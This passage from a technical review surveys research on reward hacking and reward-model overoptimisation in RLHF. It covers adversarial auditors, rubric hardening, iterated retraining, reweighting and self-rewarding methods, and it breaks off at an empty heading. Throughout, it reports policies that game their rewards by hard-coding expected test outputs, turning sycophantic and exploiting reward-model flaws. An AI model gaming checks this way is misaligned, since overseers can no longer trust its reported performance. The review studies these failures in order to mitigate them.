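Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and trained a second model, the auditor, to decide how far to trust each score. A "hacker" policy learned to earn high scores without being caught, while the auditor learned to tell its exploits from good responses by reading the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then froze the auditor and trained the final policy on

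reward = score × (auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ at 2, a probability of 0.9 preserves 81% of the score, and a probability of 0.2 preserves 4%.

This method was compared with several others on a policy with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing visible software tests with tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

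| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| No protection | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Hardening by Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained once on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

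The auditor removed almost all of the added sycophancy and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. But test gaming was still almost five times as common as in the starting policy.

The retrained reward model did worse than the auditor even though it had learned from the same hacker. Beigi and colleagues suggest that retraining is a one-time repair that the policy eventually gets around, while the auditor checks responses throughout training. But the auditor was also frozen by then, so its access to the reward model's activations may matter more. Among high-scoring responses, exploits and genuine answers had nearly the same scores, but their activations differed.

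How well the auditor detects an exploit also depends on which exploits it was trained on. One trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well but was little better than chance at detecting test gaming. The method needs access to the reward model's internals and may not work if the reward model changes during training.

Rubrics can be hardened in a similar way. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack and repair a rubric before reinforcement learning starts. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted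 change.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response receives full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Adding criteria does not explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. When Yang and colleagues asked the attacker to describe possible defects without writing a response, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

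The researchers also trained three policies with the rubrics, and their own rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The policies still did well after corrections for length and formatting, which suggests less reward hacking but does not measure it directly. The attacker is simulated, so a policy in training may find exploits that the attacker missed. If the judge wrongly confirms a defect, the repair can add a mistake to the rubric.

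### When a rule can replace the reward model

A learned reward model is unnecessary if a program can check everything that matters. The program applies the same rule to every response, however unusual, so its accuracy does not depend on training data. Ackermann and colleagues note in their work on gradient regularisation that some recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

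A policy can still exploit whatever a rule-based reward leaves out. For instance, a policy that can see the software tests may earn reward by hard-coding the expected outputs. Rules for mathematics often give separate credit for putting the answer in the required format, and a policy may improve its formatting instead of its mathematics.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a scoring method for each rubric criterion because many tasks are only partly checkable. If a question asks what time a clock in an image shows, a language model extracts the time from the response and a program compares it with the correct time. A judge model scores criteria that need interpretation, such as whether an explanation has the right meaning.

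The extractor is not given the correct answer, so it cannot copy that answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, so the judge cannot work out the answer itself and credit the response for something it did not state. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so a policy cannot compensate by doing well on minor ones. If every criterion is checkable, the method becomes ordinary training with a verifier.

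On three sets of training data, this method raised average performance across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points over training with a verifier alone. It still relies on a learned model to extract answers and judge the remaining criteria, and that model was right on 95% of criteria in a held-out test. Yu and colleagues used early stopping for both methods because performance could decline late in training, and the decline was worse with the verifier alone.

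### Frozen and updated reward models at equal cost

None of these studies compares a well-protected frozen reward model with an updated one given equal resources. Beigi and colleagues retrained a reward model on the hacker's responses, but only once and before training the final policy. Some studies of updating, such as the study of the co-training method Cooper, include a frozen baseline, but outperforming it does not show that updating is better than a well-protected frozen model.

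Protecting a frozen reward model can take enough computing time to affect the comparison with updating it. Bukharin and colleagues used 224 GPU-hours for ordinary RLHF, including 32 to train the reward model. Two rounds of hardening raised the total to 672. The extra 448 GPU-hours would be enough for 14 more rounds of reward-model training, though those rounds might also need new human labels. A fair test would give both approaches the same computing time and number of labels, then compare the resulting policies using a measure that neither had trained on.

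## What happens when the reward model is retrained in rounds on new preferences?

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences each time they retrain the reward model, so its training data stays close to the policy's current outputs. This usually delays overoptimisation and produces a better policy, but the gains shrink after a few rounds. The gains also depend on how early developers retrain the reward model in each round and what they carry over from previous rounds.

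### From Atari to chatbots

Early work on learning from human preferences updated the reward model during training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and a reward model learned from their choices while the policy trained. New comparisons arrived throughout training, though less and less often.

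The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, which worked poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced policies that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally went on indefinitely. An untrained player loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained little information about winning points.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested freezing the reward model in another way. They first trained policies on nine games, with new labels arriving throughout. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the end of the best run and used it to train a new policy from scratch. This was never significantly better than training with a reward model that was still being updated, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new policies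 exploited flaws in the frozen reward model, and their scores from it rose while their game scores collapsed.

Each of these reward models had just helped train a successful policy and was probably accurate about the behaviour that policy showed while learning, but the new policy behaved differently. A good policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is safe to reuse. When labels kept arriving, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance but no lasting reward hacking, because annotators could mark down an exploit once it was common enough to appear in the clips.

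In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied iterated RLHF to a chatbot at Anthropic. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of training data in that range. In each round, they asked crowdworkers to compare responses from the best policy so far, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, so they collected comparisons of responses from several versions of the policy at once.

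Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained in rounds, but it also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, using about 44,000 preference comparisons for each. One set of comparisons came entirely from early models. The other drew equally on early models, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and policies from the iterated process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set, so fresher data helped even when the number of labels was the same.

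Later labels are also harder to learn from. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' responses, but only 67% of comparisons between the iterated policies' responses. As responses improve, the differences between them become subtler.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar procedure for Meta's chat models. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, gathering fresh ones on the latest model before each new round of policy training. The third of five versions was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Until then, each version had trained only on the best responses sampled from the previous version. Meta added the best responses from all earlier rounds and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. The policy had forgotten a skill, which a better reward model alone might not have prevented.

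### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that outsiders could not fully reproduce these early commercial systems. Meta has since published a more detailed account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, the team collected conversations, asked annotators which of two responses was more engaging, retrained the reward models on all the data so far and used them to train the next version.

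The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators on each batch of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
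| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy on a batch was 56% to 62% before it had trained on data from that batch, and 72% to 75% afterwards. Training on new batches did not noticeably reduce accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues attribute to consistent annotation guidelines.

Changes in the policy may not explain the whole drop. The September reward model did no worse on December's batch than on October's, even though the policy had more time to change by December. Users' conversations and the pool of annotators may also have differed between batches.

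Retraining the reward model did not prevent every failure. It rated the responses of the language model's twelfth version above those of the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from user conversations, but on only 43.7% of those from internal test conversations. In a test with real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed below that limit and did better, though three versions are not much evidence for an exact threshold.

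The twelfth version had overused emojis. To reduce them, the team collected new comparisons and also changed its annotation guidelines and mix of training data. All these results concern engagement, which may differ from what is good for users.

The Chinese company MiniMax updates its reward model when it detects a problem. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company tried to remove its reward model's preference for long responses before training, by varying the training data and adding adversarial examples, but policies often learned to exploit length anyway. MiniMax now monitors length during training and recalibrates the reward model as soon as responses grow longer without getting better. This method corrects a flaw faster than updating on a fixed schedule, but only if the developers already know to look for that flaw.

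### The algorithm and its three choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, break each round into these steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters choose the better response in each pair.
3. Developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones.
4. They train a new reward model, starting from the same initial checkpoint every time.
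5. They use this reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
6. They choose a starting policy and train it on the resulting reward.

To compare the options at steps 3, 5 and 6, the researchers trained a policy with 410 million parameters using reward models with 70 million or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. They ran four rounds, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each, and repeated most settings with eight random seeds. Their KL penalty was very weak, so policies could move hundreds of nats from the starting point.

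With the best combination of choices, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed in every round, but gains levelled off after the third. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy moved beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances however the researchers combined the data. Some overoptimisation remained under every setting.

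The researchers tested training the reward model on only the latest comparisons, on an equal sample from every round with the total held constant, and on everything collected so far. Keeping everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling equally from every round was only slightly better than using the latest data.

This suggests that much of the advantage came from having more comparisons. By the fourth round, a reward model that kept everything had about four times as many as the others. A single round supplied about 1,000, roughly half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, though that threshold may not apply exactly because the models differ. Old comparisons would probably matter less to a developer who collects 100,000 new ones in each round.

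Fresh comparisons also helped, as policies trained with only the latest ones did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with the same amount of data. Keeping old data requires no extra labelling but takes more computing. Over four rounds, the reward models would train on about 10,000 comparisons in total (1,000, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000) instead of 4,000.

Developers can use the newest reward model alone, average the scores of all the reward models, take the lowest score, or average the models' weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining them gave no clear advantage over using the newest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved greatly, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of keeping all the data. Both methods run every past reward model during training, so they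 need more compute with each round.

The safest option was to restart each round from the original policy, before any reinforcement learning, and train it on the new reward model. Continuing from the latest policy saves computation but carries over any flaws it has learned. Policies that continued this way and overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy's responses are so similar that it rarely produces a better one, so even an accurate reward model has little to reinforce.

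They also tested a compromise that starts the next round partway between the last round's starting and final weights:

new start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last result

With η set to 0, training restarts from the last round's starting point, and with η set to 1, it continues from that round's final policy. Policies trained with this method improved steadily from round to round, particularly with larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Wolf and colleagues think the method might eventually match or overtake a full restart, which discards the previous round's progress and so limits how far a policy can improve.

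The choices of data and starting policy affect each other. In the earlier example about response length, people like responses of 200 words best, and a linear reward model refitted when responses centre on 300 words rewards shorter ones. This helps a policy that continues from 300 words, but a policy that restarts at 100 words would learn to write even shorter responses. After a restart, the reward model also has to be accurate on responses like those from early in training, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons.

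However, a linear model fitted equally to comparisons from around 100 and 300 words would have a slope of zero and give no guidance. The reward model also has to be flexible enough to represent a peak between those lengths. The reward models in the experiment evidently generalised better than a straight line, since restarting worked fairly well even when they had trained on only the latest comparisons.

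### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two reward models can give similar average scores while disagreeing about a small number of very good or very bad responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores from the reward model with the distribution from the gold model, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They first rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a difference in units would not count as disagreement. The squared MMD is then

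average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two scores from the reward model, and b and b′ are two from the gold model. The function k measures the similarity between two scores, which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

For example, suppose the reward model gives half of the responses a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the gold model gives 80% of them 0.5 and the remaining 20% a very low score of −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If k is exp(−difference²/2), the average similarity is 0.568 within the reward model's scores, 0.694 within the gold model's and 0.545 between the two. The squared MMD is about 0.17, which shows a difference that the mean and standard deviation don't.

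In the experiments, the MMD fell early in each round and rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. The rise was fastest in the first round, but it also occurred in later rounds, when the average scores were much closer.

Two reward models can have a low MMD and still disagree, because the statistic does not account for which response received which score. If the gold scores are symmetric around zero, a reward model could rank every response in exactly the wrong order and still have an MMD of zero. In the final round, reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, yet they produced worse policies than reward models trained on all the data.

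The study's small scale and simulated raters also limit the conclusions it supports. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, whereas people disagree with each other and annotation guidelines change. The same model labelled the comparisons and scored the policies, so a policy that exploited one of its flaws would have appeared to improve. The number of useful rounds may differ for larger models. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies sometimes peaked after fewer training steps, which would leave less time between reward model updates.

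### Does the process settle?

Ideally, iterated RLHF would arrive at a reward model that stays the same when developers train a policy on it, collect comparisons of that policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, where such a model is called "performatively stable". In the length example, the stable point is a slope of zero at 200 words, which is also the best length.

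Proofs that repeated retraining reaches a stable point assume that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can violate this assumption. With β at 0.0001, as in these experiments, the formula for the best policy implies that scoring 0.01 higher multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰. Training stops well short of that extreme, but a slight correction to the reward could still replace one dominant kind of response with another. Successive rounds might then alternate between exploits instead of settling.

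### When to refresh

Suppose a policy learns an exploit that the reward model overrates and human raters dislike. Developers sample two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ask raters to compare them. If a fraction p of responses use the exploit, then a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs contain exactly one response that uses it.

| Exploit's share of responses | Pairs with no exploit | Pairs with one exploit | Pairs with two exploits |
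|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 320 | 640 |
| 99% | 0 | 20 | 980 |

Only pairs in which exactly one response uses the exploit directly teach the reward model that the exploit is worse than the alternative. When 99% of responses use it, raters almost always choose between two exploits, and the reward model learns which version people dislike less. A refresh at that point costs as much as one at 80% but provides a sixteenth as many useful comparisons.

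With so few pairs, chance also affects the result more. If raters prefer the honest response 75% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 pairs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 points from 320 pairs.

A refresh at 1% yields no more useful pairs than one at 99%, but the exploit has done little damage by then and the policy still writes plenty of honest responses. Developers can also keep those pairs for later rounds. If they refreshed at all three points and kept all the data, the final reward model would have about 360 useful pairs instead of 20. Refreshing often enough to catch exploits as they spread therefore works well with keeping old comparisons.

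Developers can get more from a late refresh by pairing each response from the current policy with one from an earlier version. If 99% of the current policy's responses contain an exploit and 1% of the earlier version's do, about 980 of 1,000 pairs will contain exactly one exploit. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 compared responses from two different model variants, though the stated purpose was to make the responses more diverse. But the old and new versions differ in many ways, so the reward model may learn to penalise some harmless feature of the new responses instead of the exploit.

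*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows that refreshes can take effect slowly. The researchers ran five rounds on a policy in which training amplified an unwanted bias. For each refresh, they sampled four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, had the language model GPT-4.1 rank them, added the results to the existing data and restarted training from the initial policy. In the second and third rounds, the bias still spread about as fast as in the first, towards 100% of responses. It grew more slowly in the fourth round and was largely under control in the fifth, once the preference data had become less biased. By then, the policy's win rate was also improving less, so removing the bias had reduced quality somewhat.

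### Shorter rounds and better-chosen comparisons

If late refreshes waste labels, developers could make the rounds much shorter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules at Google DeepMind using a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters' choices.

One version collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's responses. Another refreshed after every 25,600 comparisons, keeping all the data but retraining both the reward model and the policy from scratch. A third updated both models after every 64 comparisons without restarting them. The second and third versions outperformed the first. The researchers note that periodic refreshing works better as the interval shrinks, but retraining both models from scratch each time soon takes too much compute. Small, continuous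 updates avoid this repeated retraining.

Their best method also chose which responses to compare. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which response in each possible pair a rater would prefer. The system then requested a label for the pair on which those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the results of training on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses.

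Sampling more responses also helps with the exploit problem. When 99% of responses are exploits, a set of 16 contains at least one honest response about 15% of the time, so up to 149 of 1,000 prompts could supply a useful pair, compared with 20 when only two responses are sampled. The system would still have to select that pair. If all 100 networks confidently overrated the exploit, their predictions would hardly vary, and the system might choose another pair.

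The tenfold reduction in labels cannot all be attributed to shorter rounds, because the method also changed the policy update in a way that kept training from collapsing. Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulated rater to provide labels and judge the final policies, so their results would not show whether the policies exploited flaws in the rater.

Human raters take longer to label responses than simulated raters, which answer immediately. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes iterated RLHF as effective but expensive and slow, because every round needs new annotations. Even with weekly batches like Meta's, developers must either pause the policy's training while they wait for labels or continue with a reward model that is already out of date.

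## Can a reward model be updated without new human labels?

Waiting for annotators slows iterated RLHF, so researchers have tried to update reward models with information they already have. They can reweight old comparisons, use the reward model's own scores as labels, or treat agreement among the policy's responses as a sign of quality. Several of these methods have produced better policies than a frozen reward model did. But none of them uses human judgments of the policy's new behaviour. If the policy starts doing something that people dislike and the old data doesn't cover, these methods can't reliably detect it.

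### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π₁ is the starting policy, πᵢ is the current one, and a and b are the two responses in a pair, the pair's weight is

w = [πᵢ(a) × πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write a and twice as likely to write b, the comparison between a and b counts six times. With enough data, this importance weighting produces the same reward model as collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the earlier example about response length, it would give less weight to comparisons of responses near 100 words and more to those near 300, and the refitted slope would turn negative. This works only if the old data includes some comparisons near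 300 words.

The weights can become extreme because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes multiply. If one comparison out of 100,000 has a weight of a million and the rest have a weight of 1, the reward model learns about as much as it would from a single comparison. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. They therefore raise the weights to a small power, which moves them all closer to 1.

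Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so they work in stages:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the starting policy's responses.
2. Train the policy on this reward model for 100,000 responses.
3. Calculate new weights for the original comparisons and retrain the reward model.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value model and the optimiser.
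5. Continue training the policy, and repeat from step 3.

They tested this on a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarised Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to label comparisons and judge the results. After three stages, the policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training (both averaged over three random seeds). With GPT-4.1 nano in place of the gold model, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points. The method increased total training time by about a fifth.

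### What the weighting adds

The method changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately. Each result comes from a single seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training with a frozen reward model | 59.6% |
| Frozen reward model, with the value model and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| Frozen reward model, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
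| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained and doesn't require changing the reward model. Another method, ProRL, resets the reference in the same way. The remaining 4.2 points may come from retraining the reward model, but the win rate in the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points across seeds.

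The weights can hardly explain the rest. In all their language-model experiments, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times more likely gets a weight of 1.014 instead of 1,000,000, and one that has become a million times less likely still gets 0.986. A second adjustment caps the weights at about 1.002. The retrained reward model is therefore trained on almost the same objective as the original.

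Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this exponent roughly averages the probability ratios over the 106 tokens of a chatbot response, but averaging would require an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large. When they tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

The results don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. If that model did as well, the benefit would have to come from something other than the correction for distribution shift. For example, two reward models trained on the same data can make different mistakes, so an exploit that worked on the old one might fail on its replacement. The toy experiment described earlier supports the principle better. With the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible result in three stages, although the task didn't involve writing text.

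### Labels from the reward model's own scores

Reweighting can only use responses that people have already compared. A reward model needs labels to learn from the policy's new responses, and developers can generate these automatically, as pseudo-labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a method that does this after every policy step. From each group of responses to a prompt, R2M takes the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and trains the reward model to prefer the higher-scored one.

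Pseudo-labels based on the reward model's own scores can reinforce its mistakes. If the reward model gives an exploit a score of 3 and an honest answer a score of 1, the pseudo-label marks the exploit as better, and training widens the gap. R2M therefore also uses the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. A small attention module extracts information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's own representation of the response. The share from the policy starts at zero and rises to 30% or 40%, depending on the policy. Training updates this module and the scoring head, the final layer that produces the score, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

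The table shows length-adjusted win rates for an 8-billion-parameter policy on dialogue and win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on summarisation. Both policies were trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing preference data, then frozen | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
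| Hidden states added, but no training of the new parts | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring head on its own labels helped a little with dialogue but lowered the summarisation win rate by more than eight points. Pseudo-labels alone can therefore produce a worse policy than a frozen reward model would. Full R2M performed best on both tasks.

R2M has a second training objective, which increases the differences between scores within each group. In the dialogue experiment, removing this objective lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%. Removing only the pseudo-labelled pairs lowered it to 31.5%, so about half of the gain over the frozen reward model remained.

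### Do the hidden states add information?

The best evidence that a reward model can improve without new human labels comes from 1,024 held-out preference pairs that neither model had labelled. The frozen reward model chose the preferred response in 72.3% of them. After R2M training, accuracy was 77.4% with one policy's hidden states and 78.6% with another's. This improvement was measured only on a fixed test.

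Hidden states also differ between exploits and ordinary responses. The R2M researchers sorted responses by hand according to whether they exploited the reward model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of hidden states was 0.67 among exploits, 0.75 among normal responses and 0.45 between the two groups. A model that reads hidden states could therefore learn to separate the groups, but it would still need information about which one is bad. Beigi and colleagues trained their auditor on examples of known exploits, whereas R2M has only the reward model's own ranking to learn from.

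Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the dialogue win rate to 25.4%, below that of the frozen reward model. The states therefore carry useful information, but they may not need to come from the current policy. The benefit might come from giving the reward model a second language model's representation of the text. R2M's ablations do not include hidden states from a frozen copy of the policy, a test that would separate the effect of adding a second model from the effect of tracking the policy as it changes.

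The policy now supplies part of its own score. Changes to its weights alter its hidden states, which could raise a response's score even if the text stayed the same. The training algorithm offers some protection because it treats each score as a fixed number and compares responses from the same version of the policy. It therefore makes higher-scoring text more likely without directly pushing the policy towards hidden states that score well. The policy could still shift towards those hidden states as a side effect over many steps. The limit of 30% or 40% reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

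### Labels from agreement between responses

Developers can also look for agreement among several responses to the same prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The policy then writes ten responses to each prompt, and another model groups the responses that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred response, and one from outside the group becomes the rejected response. The researchers add these pairs to the human comparisons, retrain the reward model, and train a new policy from the original starting point.

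With human preference data, this raised the win rate on 805 chatbot prompts from 55.1% to 57.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but the method also did better on three benchmarks with simulated raters. A second version, which creates no preference labels, trains the reward model to represent what two responses to a prompt have in common and to discard superficial differences. This version's win rate was 56.5%.

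The pseudo-labels were only slightly better than guessing. They matched a simulated rater's choices 59% of the time, compared with 56% for labels based on the old reward model's scores and 52% for labels from the policy itself. Preferred responses averaged 510 characters and rejected ones 449, so the labels may also have trained the reward model to favour longer responses.

Agreement between responses is also lowest on tasks where human judgement matters most. The method accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious", where 70% of responses fell into the largest group, but rejected a request for a short biography of a scientist, where 20% did. Good biographies can differ in many ways, so low agreement doesn't mean that the responses are bad.

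Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that it did worse than standard training in three of four settings. On summarisation with the 1-billion-parameter policy, it averaged 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for standard training, and its results varied much more between seeds.

### Self-rewarding models

A self-rewarding language model serves as its own reward model. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them, and learns from pairs of higher- and lower-scoring responses. The updated model then writes and scores the next batch. A later version also has the model evaluate its own judgements. These methods have worked mainly for following instructions and have done poorly in mathematics.

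The judge therefore changes every time the policy does, whether or not its judgement has improved. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds can make such a model more stable and that the influence of a poor starting point fades exponentially. In their analysis, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training succeeds when the model becomes confident in its own most likely response, so the proof guarantees consistency but not correctness.

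For example, suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With this reward, β at 1 and the current model as the KL reference, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The top answer rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98%, whether or not it is correct.

Reasoning training often uses a majority vote in the same way. The model answers a problem many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and answers that match it earn the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, this reward drives the policy towards its most likely answer even if that answer is wrong.

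### Do the errors compound?

A reward model can be updated without new human labels, but sometimes the whole training run fails. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards, which go to responses that match the most common answer. By step 846, the policy had learned to give 0 as its final answer whatever the question. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. Because all the responses gave the same answer, they all earned the full reward.

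*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse in a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on mathematics. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels rose briefly and then fell to zero. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among a policy's answers increased much faster when it was trained on majority-vote labels than when it was trained on correct answers, another sign that the policy was learning to make its answers match.

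Training on majority votes often works even when many of the labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this at the level of the batch. Each policy update combines the effects of many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's answers to it. If the errors on different problems point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, while the correct signal adds up.

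In five models, majority-vote updates pointed in the same direction as updates based on correct answers, after correction for sampling noise. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the majority-vote update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them.

The effect of label errors therefore depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update didn't change. A 30% chance of flipping each label shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 40%, of its original size, but it still points the right way. Flipping the same share of labels by a rule based on length destroyed the correct direction. Larger batches cannot remove this kind of error because it adds up as fast as the signal does.

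This helps explain why self-training is riskier with a learned reward model than with majority votes. A reward model that overrates long responses or apologies makes the same mistake on many prompts. Wilson and colleagues found that updates based on a learned reward model matched the correct direction less closely than majority-vote updates did. Lang and colleagues' 59% accuracy would likewise matter less if the errors were random, but errors from a preference for longer responses would not average out.

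The finding doesn't rule out a later collapse, because it covers only the direction of single updates at the stages of training the researchers examined. Once a policy gives the same wrong answer to every question, its errors are no longer unrelated. Training with correct answers also still produced a better policy in the end.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how shared errors can build up when a model judges its own work. Zhou trained policies on school mathematics problems with their written reasoning suppressed, using a judge that did not have the correct answers. During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted wrong answers, and requiring approval from three judges from different families still let through 55% of the errors. A different reward design, which Zhou calls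 "de-anchored", prevented the problem.

Other biases can grow in the same way. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to favour their own outputs and that self-rewarding training strengthens this tendency. It also cites a study in which political bias increased over repeated rounds even when the researchers prevented the model's general quality from collapsing.

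Repeated self-training can improve a judge. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), the average benchmark performance of an 11-billion-parameter judge of responses about images rose by 10% in the first round and by about 3% in each of the next three. But the experiment tested the judge on fixed benchmarks, and doing well on those is easier than staying accurate while a policy trains against the judge.

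### Slowing the feedback

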